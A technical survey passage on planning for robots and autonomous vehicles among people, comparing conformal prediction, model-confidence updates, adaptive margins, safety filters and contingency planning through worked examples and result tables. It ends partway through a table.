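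The method also assumes that people respond smoothly to the vehicle. Someone deciding whether to cross may wait if the gap is 2.9 s and go if it is 3.1 s, so a slight change in the vehicle's speed could move them several metres. The method further assumes that a person's movements depend on what the vehicle does during the encounter, and not on its reputation. Yet drivers in Soni and colleagues' study changed their behaviour because of a sticker and a few sentences about the car. If it takes months for word to spread that a vehicle always stops, recordings from the first week will miss most of the effect. Later episodes would include it, but by then the guarantee might already have failed.

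Finding a usable κ is also difficult. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a bound on how far a person's path can move, but it grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. With the figures from their car simulation, and the car and pedestrian staying at least 0.8 m apart, the bound allows the pedestrian's path to move by about 190 m for each 1 m/s change in the car's velocity. However, the simulated reaction could push the pedestrian at most 5 m off course in the 5 s available.

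They suggest estimating κ instead by trying a range of margins and measuring the largest response. On a real road, this would mean trying small margins on people before the method had shown that those margins were safe. A designer could try them in simulation or on a closed track first, but people might respond differently there.

### Simulating the response before acting

In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) simulate people's reactions before the robot moves. Their robot first makes a plan with no margin. It then simulates a crowd reacting to that plan, ranks the resulting forecast errors to set a margin, and plans again. It can repeat this several times before acting. The cycle runs fast enough for real-time use, whereas Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues need a new set of recordings for each update.

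Huang and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated trips through a crowd of ten people. They compared it with a fixed margin from simulations without a robot, and with a margin that the robot adjusted as it moved, based on recent errors. The robot forecast people's movements over the next 1.25 s and either completed that stretch before planning again or replanned every 0.25 s. A forecast counted towards coverage only if the person stayed within the margin throughout.

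| Method | Replanning interval | Coverage | Trips completed without collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 1.25 s | 85% | 99 of 100 | 11.35 s |
| Adjusted from recent errors | 1.25 s | 91% | 98 of 100 | 11.66 s |
| Simulated reactions | 1.25 s | 93% | 98 of 100 | 11.12 s |
| Fixed margin | 0.25 s | 82% | 100 of 100 | 11.25 s |
| Adjusted from recent errors | 0.25 s | 96% | 96 of 100 | 12.95 s |
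| Simulated reactions | 0.25 s | 90% | 97 of 100 | 11.33 s |

Simulating reactions gave better coverage than the fixed margin and took almost no extra time, but it did not make the trips safer. The fixed margin had the lowest coverage and the most successful trips, though differences of a few trips in 100 could be due to chance. The fixed margin's coverage stayed well above the 75% that the calibration was meant to ensure, so ignoring the robot's influence did little harm here.

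The formal guarantee applies only if the loop converges, meaning that the final plan produces the same human behaviour as the one before it. Even then, it guarantees nothing about collisions in this test, because it allows a 5% risk for each person at each of five time steps, and for ten people these risks add up to 250%. To guarantee 90% safety for the group, the robot would need a risk level of 0.2% per person and time step, which would require larger margins.

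The same program controlled the people in the robot's simulations and the people it met in the tests, and it makes everyone avoid collisions. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why one round of simulation worked about as well as ten, and they expect real crowds to need more rounds. But extra rounds only help the plan and the simulated crowd agree with each other. If the simulated people always step aside and some real people don't, the margin can converge and still be too small. The designer could find this out only from recordings of people responding to the robot's actual driving.

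## Adjusting the pessimism during operation

Recalibrating after each episode leaves the margin fixed during the episode, however bad the forecasts are. A vehicle can react sooner by comparing each forecast with what the person does next. It can use the comparison to estimate model confidence, which is how far to trust the model with this person. Alternatively, it can count how often people leave the prediction set and widen the set when this happens too often.

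### Reading irrational behaviour as a fault in the model

Economists and cognitive scientists often model people as roughly rational, meaning that they are more likely to take an action the better it serves their goal:

$$P(u) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(u')}}$$

Here $Q(u)$ is how well action $u$ serves the goal, and the sum runs over every available action. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. When β is large, the person almost always takes the best one. Researchers traditionally called β the person's rationality.

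*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed treating β as a measure of how well the robot's model predicts the person, rather than how rational the person is. Someone who walks around a coffee spill looks irrational to a robot whose model leaves out the spill. If the robot lowers β when this happens, its forecast spreads over more directions and it gives the person more room.

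Fisac and colleagues used a small quadcopter that flew at up to 0.25 m/s around a person walking at about 1 m/s. The robot kept a probability for each of about ten values of β and updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action it observed. It accepted a path only if the predicted chance of collision was 1% or less. With a fixed β, it came dangerously close to a person who was avoiding an obstacle the robot didn't know about. Fisac and colleagues assumed that people do not react to the robot, which is more plausible for a small drone than for a car.

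### One update in numbers

Nakamura and Bansal adapted this to cars in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*. Their predictor forecasts another driver's acceleration and steering as bell curves, and the robot car divides the variance of each curve by β. The forecast is unchanged when β = 1, and each curve becomes 5.8 times as wide when β = 0.03, the lowest value they allowed.

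Suppose the car considers these two values equally likely, and the driver's acceleration turns out to be three standard deviations from the forecast. Considering acceleration alone, the update goes as follows:

1. Compare how well each value explains the action. The wide curve gives it 13.6 times the probability density that the narrow one does.
2. Apply Bayes' rule. Belief in the low value rises from 0.5 to 13.6/14.6, or about 0.93.
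3. Average the two values using the new beliefs: 0.932 × 0.03 + 0.068 × 1 ≈ 0.096.
4. Widen the forecast. The predicted spread grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.096}$, or about 3.2.

Any action more than about 1.9 standard deviations from the forecast lowers the car's confidence, and any closer action raises it.

A long run of accurate forecasts would make the car slow to detect a change. After 20 actions exactly as forecast, its belief in the low value would be below one in a quadrillion, and it would take 14 such surprises in a row to make the low value more likely than the high one. Both research teams therefore reduce the weight of old evidence by moving the beliefs slightly back towards their starting values at each step. If the car gives the original even odds a 10% weight each time, its belief in the low value is at least 5% before every update. One surprise then raises it to at least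 42%, and a second to at least 91%.

Confidence can also return too soon. Without fading, three actions that exactly match the forecast would cut the belief in the low value from 0.93 to 0.07. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb unexpectedly, pauses and then runs, the vehicle could become confident in its forecasts again during the pause.

Choosing a lower minimum for β makes this worse. In one of their driving tests, Nakamura and Bansal found that confidence returned earlier when the minimum was lower. A very wide curve gives little probability to any single action, so each action that matches the forecast is strong evidence against that curve. Such an action is 0.17 times as likely under β = 0.03 as under β = 1, but 0.55 times as likely under β = 0.3. Lowering the minimum to allow for wilder behaviour therefore also shortens the time the car stays cautious.

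### Two driving cases

Nakamura and Bansal tested their method on two scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They chose manoeuvres that are rare in the collection, expecting their predictor, Trajectron++, to forecast them badly. In one scene, a driver starts a U-turn from the rightmost lane. In the other, a driver pulls out past a stop sign while the surrounding cars stay still. The robot car approached each intersection at 21 m/s and could avoid a collision only by braking.

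| Scene | Model confidence | Distance from stop line when it detected the danger | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-turn | Not used | 10.49 m | Maximum, 10 m/s² | Collision |
| U-turn | Updated | 52.46 m | 4.2 m/s² | Stopped in time |
| Stop sign | Not used | 5.83 m | Maximum | Collision |
| Stop sign | Updated | 47.8 m | 4.61 m/s² | Stopped in time |

Updating the confidence gave the car about 2 s more warning in each scene. This made the difference because it needed 22 m to stop even at maximum braking. (A figure caption in the paper gives 37.3 m instead of 47.8 m for the stop sign, which would also have been enough.)

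These results show that the method can work, but not how well it works in general. Nakamura and Bansal chose the minimum of 0.03 by hand so that the car would be safe in these same two scenes without being overly cautious. They did not measure how often the car would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

The car also planned against only the central 7.5% of the predicted probability for each control. This range extends 0.09 standard deviations either side of the forecast at full confidence and 0.54 at the lowest. After the update in the example, it would extend 0.30, so the car still wouldn't guard against a repeat of the unexpected action it had just observed.

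The prediction sets were still wide enough in these scenes, partly because the calculation lets the other driver hold the most extreme allowed control for the whole 3 s forecast. Nakamura and Bansal chose 7.5% to make the sets about as large as those obtained by random sampling in Trajectron++, so the figure is a tuning setting and does not imply any particular coverage.

### Fewer interventions when drivers cooperate

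Tian and colleagues used model confidence, β, to set the action bound in the safety game. Their model treats the other driver as either a leader, who expects the robot car to make room, or a follower, who makes room for it. The robot car estimates both the driver's role and β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. It discards sequences of driver actions with a probability below 0.001 and sets the action bound to the most extreme acceleration and steering in the remaining sequences. If the driver fits neither role, the estimate of β falls, the car discards fewer sequences, and the bound widens towards the driver's physical limits.

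They simulated a roundabout and a highway lane change, with 20 encounters for each combination of scenario, driver and method. Some drivers followed the model, some followed it imperfectly, and some held their controls constant as a distracted driver might. The table gives the override rate, the average number of time steps per encounter in which the safety controller took over.

| Scenario | Driver | Always using physical limits | Using model confidence |
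|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout | Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Highway | Follows the model | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Highway | Follows it imperfectly | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Highway | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 |

Neither method had any collisions. With drivers who followed the model, confidence cut interventions by 80% at the roundabout and by two-thirds on the highway. With distracted drivers, the robot car was almost as cautious as if it had always assumed the physical limits.

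When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate and trusted the model completely, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of roundabout encounters. They also tried the confidence estimate with a simpler model in which drivers ignore the robot car. Drivers who did react then looked unpredictable, and the override rate was 24.7, slightly higher than with the physical limits. A confidence estimate can therefore reduce caution only if the underlying model explains people well.

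Each test had only 20 encounters, so seeing no collisions is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The distracted drivers were also a fairly easy test of the estimate, because they departed from the model throughout. A driver who first makes room and then speeds up would be harder to handle, because the action bound would already have shrunk by then. Tian and colleagues also replayed recorded traffic, but the people in those recordings could not respond to the robot car.

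Later work has made the forecasts faster. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate many paths a person might take, in parallel on a graphics processor, instead of calculating a probability for every position the person might reach. They note that this calculation had limited earlier demonstrations to slow robots and at most two people. Their method produces 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and they used it to steer a real robot among several people.

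Their robot estimates β jointly with the person's goal, so it can be confident about how someone walks to one shelf in a shop and unsure how they walk to another. It keeps these estimates fixed within each forecast and doesn't account for how later observations will change them. Its route planner penalises positions where the chance of collision is 10% or more, a much looser threshold than the 1% that Fisac and colleagues used.

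### Adjusting the margin after each miss

Model confidence comes with no promise about coverage, because the update relies on the model's own probabilities. Feedback from misses can control coverage without trusting those probabilities. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a rule that changes the risk level after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

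The target risk level α stays fixed, while the working level $\alpha_t$ determines which calibration error becomes the margin. The miss term is 1 if the person left the prediction set and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With the 99 encounters from the kerb, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, three misses in a row have this effect:

| After | Working risk level | Rank | Margin | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
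| Start | 0.100 | 90 | 0.8 m | passes |
| First miss | 0.055 | 95 | 1.1 m | passes |
| Second miss | 0.010 | 99 | 2.6 m | brakes |
| Third miss | −0.035 | none | 4 m (physical limit) | brakes |

Each covered prediction raises the working level by 0.005, so it takes nine to undo one miss. After the third miss, nine covered predictions bring the margin back to 2.6 m, 18 bring it to 1.1 m, and 27 bring it to 0.8 m. The rule therefore relaxes much more slowly than the β update, which needed only three good forecasts.

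The rule limits the total number of misses for a simple reason. Once the working level is negative, the vehicle uses the physical limit, and nobody can leave a set that includes everywhere they could go. The working level then rises again, so it can never fall below −γ. Adding up all the adjustments since the start gives

$$\text{misses in } T \text{ predictions} \ \le\ \alpha T + \frac{\alpha_1 + \gamma}{\gamma}$$

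In the example, where the starting level $\alpha_1$ is 0.1, this is three more than 10% of the predictions. The bound holds even if people change their behavior in response to the vehicle, so the designer does not need to estimate how strongly they respond.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on share-price volatility, using a step size of 0.005. At the kerb, this smaller step would keep the margin steadier but raise the number of extra misses allowed from three to 21.

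### How a good average can hide a run of misses

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A quiet period can make the vehicle less cautious just before it needs more caution. Suppose 100 people in a row stand still at the kerb, exactly as forecast. The working risk level rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the margin shrinks to the 40th smallest calibration error. If a school then lets out and the children behave very differently, the margin could be too small for 14 of them in a row before it widens to the physical limit. That is 14 misses in 114 predictions, which the bound allows.

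A designer can prevent this by capping the working level at 0.1. By the same argument, the number of misses in any stretch of predictions is then at most 10% of the predictions plus three, even after a quiet period. The drawback is that the vehicle keeps a margin of at least 0.8 m even where people are very predictable.

### Smoother corrections

The rule can also produce sudden jumps, as when one miss takes the margin from 1.1 m to 2.6 m. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid these jumps by borrowing from PID control, a standard way to keep a machine at a set temperature or speed. Their method combines three corrections:

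- *Proportional:* a miss widens the margin by a set distance, and a covered prediction narrows it by a smaller one.
- *Integral:* a further correction depends on the running total of misses above or below the target. It grows steeply if the total gets too large.
- *Derivative:* a second model forecasts the errors themselves, so the margin can change before any misses occur. At a kerb, such a model might learn that errors rise when a school lets out.

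The proportional correction usually uses a step of a tenth of the largest recent error. At the kerb, the step is 0.26 m, so with a 10% risk level each miss adds 0.234 m to the margin and each covered prediction removes 0.026 m. Three misses take the margin from 0.8 m to 1.03 m, 1.27 m and just over 1.5 m. The vehicle therefore starts braking after the third miss, one later than before, and its margin does not pass 2.6 m until the eighth. The steadier margin reduces needless stops but exposes more people to risk while it adjusts.

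This method also guarantees coverage only in the long run. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani applied it to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a target coverage of 80%. During a ten-week stretch of the 2020–21 winter wave, the original forecast ranges missed the true figure eight times. The adjusted ranges missed it three times, partly because the second model had learned from errors in other states.

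*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the proportional and integral corrections to guide a robot through crowds. The robot forecasts 12 steps ahead and adjusts a separate margin for each step. It learns the error of a 12-step forecast only 12 steps later, so it stores each margin and compares the error with the margin it used when it made the forecast. Before acting, it checks its plan against the margins and looks for a safer action if the plan fails the check.

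The proven limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone is the target rate, plus the share of steps in which the robot loses track of a person or finds no action that passes its check, plus an allowance that shrinks over time. Counting the steps in which no action passes is more honest than assuming that braking always works. But the allowance shrinks slowly. If the designer sets its scaling constant to 1, the allowance is still 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 11 after a million. A smaller constant gives a tighter limit, but the margin becomes infinite after fewer misses.

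Guo and colleagues compared three ways of adjusting the margins in a simulated crowd of eight people walking in random directions. They ran ten trials per setting, and a trip with a collision could still count as completed.

| Adjustment | Trips completed | Trips with a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| Proportional | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s |
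| Proportional and integral | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

Adaptive conformal inference repeatedly produced infinite margins that left the robot no path. The smoother methods removed most of this excess caution, but they did not reduce collisions, and the integral correction made little difference. With ten trials, the difference between 10% and 20% is one trial. Guo and colleagues also showed that the system works in real time on a four-legged robot's own computers.

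Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, adjust the shape of the prediction set as well as its size. They replace the circle around each forecast with an ellipse that stretches in the directions of past errors. At the kerb, such an ellipse could allow for a lot of drift along the pavement without extending into the road. They adjust the ellipse's size using several step sizes at once and favour whichever has worked best recently. Compared with adaptive circles, the ellipses covered 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points more of people's true positions with 60% less area.

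In simulated crowds that moved differently from those in training, their robot collided 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points less often than robots using the best earlier methods. They had also trained it to avoid rare but serious encounters, so the ellipses may account for only part of this improvement. They cap each ellipse at the size of a circle with a 1 m radius. The long-run guarantee depends on the ellipses being able to grow enough to stop a run of misses, which the cap may prevent.

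*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the confidence level so that the robot still has a feasible path. This keeps the robot moving, but it can lower the confidence level in tight spaces, where an error may be more dangerous. The risks also add up along the path, so 20 checks at 95% confidence each give no guarantee for the path as a whole.

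### Adjusting caution from losses

All these methods treat a miss as a failure even if it has no effect on safety, as when a person runs along the pavement away from the crossing. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the system's decisions directly instead:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\varepsilon - \text{loss}_t)$$

Here λ is how boldly the system acts, ε is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is the step size. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and could be 1 whenever the vehicle passes within a metre of someone. The system becomes more cautious when the loss is above ε and bolder when it is below ε. The person running along the pavement causes no loss, so they do not make the vehicle more cautious.

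The guarantee needs some level of caution, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, that brings the average loss down to the target within $K$ steps. The average loss after $t$ steps is then at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}$$

Suppose the target is 1%, the system starts ten step sizes bolder than the safe level, and $K$ is 3. Over 1,000 encounters, the total loss could be up to 23, with 10 from the target and 13 from the time needed to adjust.

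A prediction set can always satisfy this condition by including everything, but a vehicle may have no safe option. If someone steps out 2 m ahead of it, even full braking may not prevent a collision. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that designers need to know the particular system to show that a safe level exists. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which extends the method to several robots moving around one another, relies on the same condition.

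Lekeufack and colleagues tested a simulated robot crossing a busy area in one video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a set of overhead recordings of pedestrians. The loss depended on the distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 m.

| Method | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.06 m | yes |
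| Adaptive conformal inference, fastest run | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.77 m | yes |
| Adjusted from losses, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.30 m | yes |
| Adjusted from losses, η = 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | 3.79 m | no |
| Adjusted from losses, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.60 m | no |
| Always cautious | never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.29 m | no |

With a large enough step size, the robot reached its goal about 29% faster than with adaptive conformal inference and did not collide with anyone. With a step size of 50, it adapted too slowly and collided.

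Every run in the table met the 2 m target, including the three with collisions. The robot that ignored people had a higher average distance than the ones that adjusted their pessimism based on losses, because it spent most of its short trip far from anyone. Average distance is therefore a poor loss for preventing collisions. A loss that counts only close approaches would reflect the danger better, though it would give the robot less warning before one happened.

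Some of the collisions under adaptive conformal inference happened when the robot had stopped because its prediction sets left it no path, and pedestrians then walked into it. The pedestrians were replayed from recordings made without the robot there, so they could not step around it as real people might.

### Evidence that arrives too late to brake

All these adjustments depend on seeing the person do something unexpected while there is still time to respond. Suppose the vehicle at the kerb takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s². At its speed of 5 m/s, it needs 5 m to stop, so it must start responding at least 1 s before it would reach the crossing. A person who stands still until 0.9 s before the vehicle arrives and then runs at 2 m/s covers 1.8 m, which is enough to enter its path.

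Until the last chance to brake, the person has done exactly what the model forecast, so model confidence is high. Adaptive conformal inference detects the error only when the 2 s forecast ends, as the vehicle reaches the crossing, so the wider margin can protect only the next person. In Nakamura and Bansal's two scenes, by contrast, the other driver began the unexpected manoeuvre early enough for the robot car to stop.

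*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) draws a similar distinction between conformal methods that adapt in advance to changes caused by a system's own actions and those, such as conformal decision theory, that adjust after seeing the results. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* adjusts the margin without waiting for a miss. It uses the margins from simulated encounters to train a second model, which predicts the margin needed in the current scene. The robot then updates its margin at every time step, using information such as the relative speeds of the people around it. A vehicle could use the same approach to widen its margin when it detects a ball rolling towards the road. But the second model learns from simulated people, so it can miss warning signs that the simulation leaves out.

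Some people give no warning, so the vehicle can allow for them only by being cautious in advance. If it approached the kerb at 2.5 m/s, its last chance to brake would come 0.75 s before the crossing. Someone who set off after that at 2 m/s could not cover the 1.5 m to the vehicle's path before it arrived. This protection does not depend on the forecast, but the vehicle would have to slow down for everyone standing at the kerb, including those who never step off.

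## Planning against the set without freezing

A robot can freeze in a crowd, stopping or making needless evasive moves, even when it forecasts each person's path correctly. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described this as the "freezing robot" problem. A smaller margin doesn't always help, because how much a prediction set hinders the robot depends on how the planner uses it as well as on its size.

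### Why good forecasts are not enough in a crowd

Uncertain forecasts are one cause of freezing. If a robot assumes that people keep their present velocity, its uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts, until the prediction sets fill the gaps between people. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) accepts that better forecasts help in sparse crowds but argues that even perfect forecasts don't prevent freezing when people walk shoulder to shoulder.

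Suppose three people, each 0.5 m wide, walk abreast down a corridor 2.5 m wide, with gaps of 0.25 m between them and at the walls. A robot 0.4 m wide can't fit through any gap, even with no safety margin. People get past such groups because somebody makes room. If one person moves 0.2 m towards the wall, a gap of 0.45 m opens and the robot fits. A planner that forecasts each person separately doesn't account for people making room.

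Trautman and Krause's alternative, *interacting Gaussian processes*, forecasts the people and the robot together:

1. Forecast a range of smooth paths for each person, and for the robot given its destination.
2. Draw many combinations, each containing one path for everybody.
3. Give more weight to combinations in which everybody keeps apart.
4. Find the most likely combination, move the robot one step along its own path, and start again with new observations.

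In step 3, every pair of paths contributes a factor at every moment:

$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d/(2h^2)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets how much room they keep, and α (not the risk level here) sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99 and $2h^2$ = 0.5 m, the factor is 0.01 if the paths meet, 0.64 at half a metre and 0.98 at 2 m. A combination where the robot heads for a narrow gap and someone moves aside can therefore be more likely than one where it stops.

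*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. In each of 488 runs, a robot had to travel 6 m through the crowd. An extended version of the method, which also estimated where people were heading, performed about as well as a human operator at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and one that only reacted to people nearby failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

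The crowd may have been unusually accommodating. Trautman and colleagues kept an operator within a few metres of the robot and acknowledge that this probably influenced people. They also gave the robot a sun hat and a tablet for a face, because diners had barely noticed an earlier version.

The method assumes people are likely to make room for the robot, and it offers no protection from someone who doesn't. *Frozone* (2020) tries to reduce freezing by predicting which pedestrians are likely to block the robot, without assuming they will cooperate. It is designed for crowds of up to one person per square metre. In denser crowds, according to the paper, it is hard to avoid freezing completely unless people cooperate.

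### Keeping the ability to respond

When the person is at the kerb and the vehicle is 10 m away, travelling at 5 m/s, the person could reach any point within 4 m before the vehicle arrives. This circle covers the road ahead, so a planner that must keep its whole route outside it is blocked. Driving more slowly makes this worse, because the radius grows by 2 m for every extra second the vehicle takes to arrive.

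However, the vehicle can keep moving without a route that is safe all the way past the person, as long as it can still stop in time. If it takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 2.5 m before the brakes act and 3.1 m while braking, about 5.6 m in all. It can therefore keep its speed for the first 4.4 m, or nearly 0.9 s, even if the person might dash into the road at any moment. During that time the person may step out, walk away or go on waiting.

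If the person is still waiting, the vehicle has to slow down, but it doesn't have to stop. At 2 m/s it can stop within 1.5 m, and if it is closer than that, it reaches the crossing before the person could. This ignores the vehicle's length, so someone could still walk into its side. Slowing gradually to 2 m/s, while always keeping enough room to stop, makes the vehicle about 0.8 s late at the crossing. This planner allows for the same 2 m/s dash as the planner that finds no way past.

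*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that planners that avoid forward reachable sets tend to be overly conservative because they ignore the robot's ability to take evasive action later. The safety game includes that ability.

### What a safety filter needs

A safety filter applies the same reasoning to whatever action the system's ordinary program proposes. It has three parts:

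- The *fallback* is a manoeuvre that keeps the system safe, such as braking at 4 m/s².
- The *monitor* checks whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action.
- The *intervention* is the rule for changing the action if the fallback would not work. The simplest rule replaces the action with the fallback.

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) calls the simplest kind of filter "last-resort" because it takes over completely at the last safe moment. That moment depends on the fallback. With the person and the prediction set unchanged, a vehicle whose fallback brakes at only 2 m/s² needs 8.75 m to stop, so the filter must intervene after 1.25 m instead of 4.4 m. At 1.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 10.8 m, and the filter must intervene immediately.

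A badly designed safety controller can be slow and unsafe at once. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, simulated a robot arm reaching for objects on a table beside a person. With a hand-tuned safety controller, the arm collided with the person in 19.1% of 1,000 trials and ran out of time in about another 29%. This controller sometimes relied on more force than the arm's motors could supply. A policy trained on the safety game, which respected those limits, collided in 1.4% of trials and ran out of time in 1.6%. The policy had also learned to reach for the objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety controller.

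### Two plans with a shared beginning

A last-resort filter does not prepare for its own interventions, so they can be abrupt. *Contingency planning* prepares for them by making two plans that begin the same way, one for the most likely behaviour and one for everything in the prediction set.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine this with prediction sets that the car learns as it drives. The inputs are noisy measurements of the other vehicles' positions and speeds, and a first guess at how hard each driver might accelerate, brake or steer. The car then repeats these steps every 0.08 s:

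1. Calculate each driver's latest acceleration, forwards and sideways.
2. If it lies outside the ellipse of accelerations allowed for that driver, enlarge the ellipse to include it.
3. Use the ellipse to calculate everywhere the driver could be over the next 4 s.
4. Plan two paths together. The *nominal path* avoids the other vehicles' forecast positions, and the *contingency path* avoids their whole reachable sets. The two must coincide for the first 0.4 s.
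5. Drive the first step and plan again.

Yang and colleagues tested this in simulation with recorded motorway traffic. A driver began to change lanes, paused, and then suddenly cut across as the robot car approached at 20 m/s. The researchers ran each planner 33 times, with different starting distances.

| Planner | Collisions | Closest distance | Average speed | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
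| Forecast only | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s | 3.2 m/s³ |
| Two paths, fixed wide sets | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s | 7.1 m/s³ |
| One path, learned sets | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s | 10.2 m/s³ |
| Two paths, learned sets | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s | 3.1 m/s³ |

The last two planners learned their sets in the same way. The one that had to keep a single path clear of them averaged 14.3 m/s, while the one that only had to keep a contingency path clear averaged 19.3 m/s. They also used different optimisation programs, which may account for some of the difference. The two-path planner gave a much smoother ride as well, as measured by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

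Two settings control the trade-off between exploiting the forecast and protecting against the worst case. One is the length of the beginning that the nominal and contingency paths share. At the kerb, the nominal path passes the person and the contingency path stops. Sharing 0.4 s at full speed leaves the vehicle 8 m in which to stop. Sharing 1.6 s at full speed would leave only 2 m, so the vehicle must start slowing immediately. In Yang and colleagues' tests at a junction, sharing 1.6 s or more made the car slow down until the other driver's intention was clear.

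The other setting is the weight the planner gives to the speed and comfort of each path. With most of the weight on the nominal path, the car drives as if the forecast were right, even though the contingency path might be unpleasant. Shifting weight to the contingency path makes the car slow earlier and more noticeably. The contingency path has to avoid the whole reachable set whatever the weights, so a designer can use the forecast to choose a comfortable plan without relying on it to prevent a collision.

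The protection still depends on the learned set. Yang and colleagues' proof applies only while no driver does anything that would enlarge that driver's ellipse within the planning horizon, so it doesn't cover the moment when a steady driver first swerves. They deliberately started with a narrow ellipse, allowing 0.2 m/s² of acceleration or braking. With that limit, the person at the kerb could move only 0.4 m in 2 s, and neither path would allow for a step into the road. A designer could start from physical limits instead, but then the car would have nothing to learn, because the ellipses can only grow.

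The absence of collisions is also limited evidence. All 33 runs repeated the same cut-in, and even if they were independent, having no collisions would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 9%.

### Planning for what the system will learn

Contingency planning lets a vehicle wait for more information, but Yang and colleagues' planner doesn't calculate what that information might be. Hu and colleagues point out that earlier provably safe methods assumed the robot would learn nothing more about the person for the rest of the encounter. Their *Deception Game* includes that future learning in the safety game.

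In their main example, a robot car meets someone crossing the road and doesn't know whether the person is on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s either way across the road, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. The designer supplies these limits, a rule for updating the probability of each type, and a threshold ε. The method then works as follows:

1. Describe each situation by everyone's positions and speeds together with the robot's current beliefs about the person.
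2. Let the adversary use a type's actions only while the robot gives that type a probability of at least ε.
3. After each action, update both the physical situation and the beliefs.
4. Solve the safety game over all these combined situations, to find the robot's best action in each.

The adversary can try to deceive the robot by behaving ambiguously and attacking later, but until then it has to avoid actions that would reveal its type, which limits what it can do. The robot can also act to make the adversary reveal its type. In one simulated encounter, the person switched between pedestrian and Segway movements for 4.4 s. The car steered left, and when the person moved to block it, the movement showed that they were a pedestrian. The car then turned right and passed in front, because a pedestrian could not get back in time.

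Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified version that they could solve almost exactly, running 1,000 random encounters for each policy. The threshold was 20%, but in half of the tests the person broke the method's assumption by taking the actions of types that the robot gave a probability as low as 5%.

| Robot's policy | Failures, assumption holds | Average time | Failures, assumption broken | Average time |
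|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likelier type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Guard against types above the threshold, ignoring future learning | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Always guard against both types | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the assumption held, the Deception Game was as safe as always guarding against both types and almost as fast as trusting the likelier one. The robot saved time by assuming that the person would give some warning before doing anything the robot had stopped guarding against. Someone who stands still at a kerb and then runs may give no such warning. Setting ε to zero removes the assumption, but then the robot has to guard against every type all the time.

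### Solving the game approximately

The exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Hu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning for the full version of the example, which added nine possible destinations. In this method, the robot and the adversary improve by playing against each other in simulation. They acknowledge that this gives no theoretical safety guarantee. The table shows failure rates over 1,000 encounters.

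| Robot's policy | People heading for a goal, with some randomness | Adversary, assumption holds | Adversary, assumption broken |
|---|---|---|---|
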